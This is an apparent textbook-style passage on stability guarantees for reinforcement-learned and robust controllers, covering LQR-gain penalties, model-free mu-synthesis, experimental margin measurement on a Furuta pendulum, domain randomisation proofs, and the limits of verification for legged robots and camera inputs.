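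In *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that standard reinforcement learning typically guarantees only "practical stability", where the state gets close to the operating point but may keep oscillating around it.

Their method collects data near the operating point, fits a linear model and calculates its LQR gain. Training then penalises the policy if its slope at that point differs from this gain. Afterwards, they subtract the command the policy gives at the operating point. Otherwise, even a tiny leftover command would prevent the state from settling there. With u = −1.5·x + 0.01, for instance, our robot would stay at a lean of 0.02.

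The penalty encourages the right slope but doesn't enforce it, so Quartz and colleagues verify the finished policy with a solver.

### Learning a robust controller without a model

The adversarial μ-synthesis method of Keivan and colleagues directly optimizes a controller's tolerance to model error. They tested it on two masses joined by a spring, a system with four states and two motors, and allowed for a 25% error at each motor. The learned controller's upper bound on μ was within 2% of the bound for a controller produced by ordinary model-based design.

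Learning took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, which is much slower than model-based design. The method has no proof of convergence, and it needs a stabilising controller to start from and a simulator in which it can inject signals where errors might occur.

The certificate is also weaker, because the method estimates the loop's gain from runs of finite length, which usually gives too low a value. For the robot with k = 1.5, the true gain from push to lean is 2, but the largest gain is 1.88 over any ten-step run and 1.998 over any hundred-step run. With the ten-step estimate, the small-gain theorem would put the largest tolerable error in a at 0.53, when the true limit is 0.5.

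Keivan and colleagues add a small allowance to each estimate and have to tune the allowance from case to case. They could confirm their final bound because they knew the plant's equations. Without those equations, the same procedure gives a good estimate of robustness but no proof.

### Measuring margins by experiment

Margins can also be measured without a model, on the machine itself. Turchetta and colleagues did this for a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. To measure the delay margin, they start the pendulum near upright, delay the controller's measurements and see whether the pendulum stays up. They use a binary search to find the longest delay the controller tolerates. For the gain margin, they scale the motor command instead of delaying the measurements.

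Each trial lasts five seconds. It counts as stable if, during the last second, the pendulum stays within 4 degrees of upright and the arm within 8 degrees of its target. The controller must pass five trials at a given delay or gain.

They combined these measurements with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next controller to try. Some searches maximised only the return, while others looked for good trade-offs between return and a margin. They ran the searches in simulation and then tested the controllers on the real pendulum:

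| Training objective | Average return | Failures | Failures with 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | −0.150 | 80% | 100% |
| Return and delay margin | −0.044 | 32% | 84% |
| Return and gain margin | −0.003 | 0% | 0% |

Taking the stability margin into account when choosing a controller also improved the return on the real pendulum, because controllers chosen only for their simulated return often failed on the hardware. But when two controllers were trained on the hardware instead and tested with 5 g of extra mass and added noise, neither failed, and the one trained for a margin had the lower return, −0.366 against −0.259.

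These are strong experimental results, but they don't prove a margin. Each failure rate comes from five controllers with five runs each. For any one controller, five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Short trials can also miss instability that grows slowly. Turchetta and colleagues used longer simulations to reject controllers that had seemed stable at first. They also state that their method gives no formal guarantee on the estimation error.

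### Training on many sampled plants

The most common approach in robotics is domain randomisation, where the learning algorithm trains one policy on many simulated plants with different masses, lengths or motor strengths. The random input gains in Doyle's example were a simple case of this.

For linear plants with quadratic cost, the algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* starts from a controller that stabilises every sampled plant. It then limits the size of each update so that the next controller provably stabilises them all too and has a lower average cost. The paper demonstrates this on 50 pendulums with masses and lengths up to 25% from nominal.

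*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradually raising the discount factor, as described earlier for a single plant, can also produce a suitable starting controller for many plants. It also proves that gradient descent from that controller reaches the lowest average cost over the sampled plants if they are similar enough.

The proof's definition of "similar enough" is extremely strict. For the robot with a = 2 and b = 1 and a cost of x² + u², the plants must differ by less than one part in a billion. In a set this small, the cost bounds also imply stability for the unsampled plants. The researchers expect a much weaker condition to be enough. In their experiments, gradient descent failed to converge only when no single controller could stabilise all the sampled plants.

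For a set of realistic size, stabilising the samples doesn't prove stability for the rest. Suppose the robot's motor strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal. With k = 1.5, the robot falls if the strength is below 0.667, as it is for 8% of motors. If ten motors are sampled, there is a 42% chance that none is in that range and the controller passes every test. Any k between 1.67 and 2.14 would stabilise the whole set.

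Testing on new samples gives a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 new plants are all stable, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the distribution is unstable. The samples must be new because the algorithm has already adjusted the controller to suit the old ones. The percentage depends on the distribution the designer chose. If the real robot is one of the unstable plants, it will fall every time.

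Nor is it enough to test the extremes. Consider

x₁(t+1) = 1.1·(1 + δ)·x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 1.1·(1 − δ)·x₁(t)

where δ is fixed between −1 and 1. At either extreme, the state reaches zero within two steps. At δ = 0, however, both states grow by 10% per step.

In theory, such instability would be ruled out because it makes the average cost over the whole distribution infinite, as in Doyle's example. But an infinite cost gives an algorithm no useful gradient, so the algorithm Fujinami and colleagues use in their work on sample efficiency leaves out any sampled plant that the current controller doesn't stabilise. As a result, the plants on which the controller most needs to improve don't affect the next update. The algorithm worked in their experiments, but they have no proof that it converges.

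The same work gives an example in which planning for the whole set clearly helps. The true plant has a = 1.05, but the designer's estimate is 1.01, and the objective penalises control effort heavily. The best controller for the estimated plant has a gain of 0.042, so the true plant's state still grows by about 0.8% per step. Robust control over any interval between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true value stabilises the plant.

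In the paper's simulations, domain randomisation also needed less data to stabilise the plant than designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. The paper does not prove this advantage, because a controller that performs well on average over the sampled plants might still perform badly on those near the true plant.

### Larger robots, contact and cameras

Learning works on much larger systems than verification does. Westenbroek and colleagues used five minutes of data from a real four-legged robot to improve its walking. The robot has 18 degrees of freedom, and so at least 36 positions and velocities. Their stability theorem requires the policy's cost to be close enough to optimal at every state, which five minutes of data can't establish.

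Contact with the ground is another obstacle. When a foot lands, its speed changes almost instantly and so do the robot's equations of motion. Four feet can be on or off the ground in 16 combinations, and a Lyapunov function has to account for every combination that can occur and for the impacts between them. Most of the quadratic-constraint tests also start from a linear model built around a single operating point, and a walking robot has no such point.

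The verification problem is difficult even to state when the network's input is a camera image. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and the solver would need a description of every image the camera could produce at each state, in any lighting.

A common simplification is to assume a limit on the network's error in estimating the lean from the image. If the error never exceeds 0.1, the robot with k = 1.5 eventually stays within about 0.3 of upright. The proof is simple, but the limit of 0.1 usually comes from tests on a sample of images, and the result may not hold if the error is larger on other images.

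The designer can avoid analysing the network by limiting the size of its commands. Suppose the controller with k = 1.5 gets the lean from an ordinary sensor, and a network that reads camera images may add a command of at most 0.1. Without other disturbances, a robot that starts upright then never leans beyond 0.2, or 0.26 if the motor's strength may be off by 10%. These bounds hold however badly the network is trained. But the proof only shows that the lean stays bounded, and such a small command may not improve the return much.
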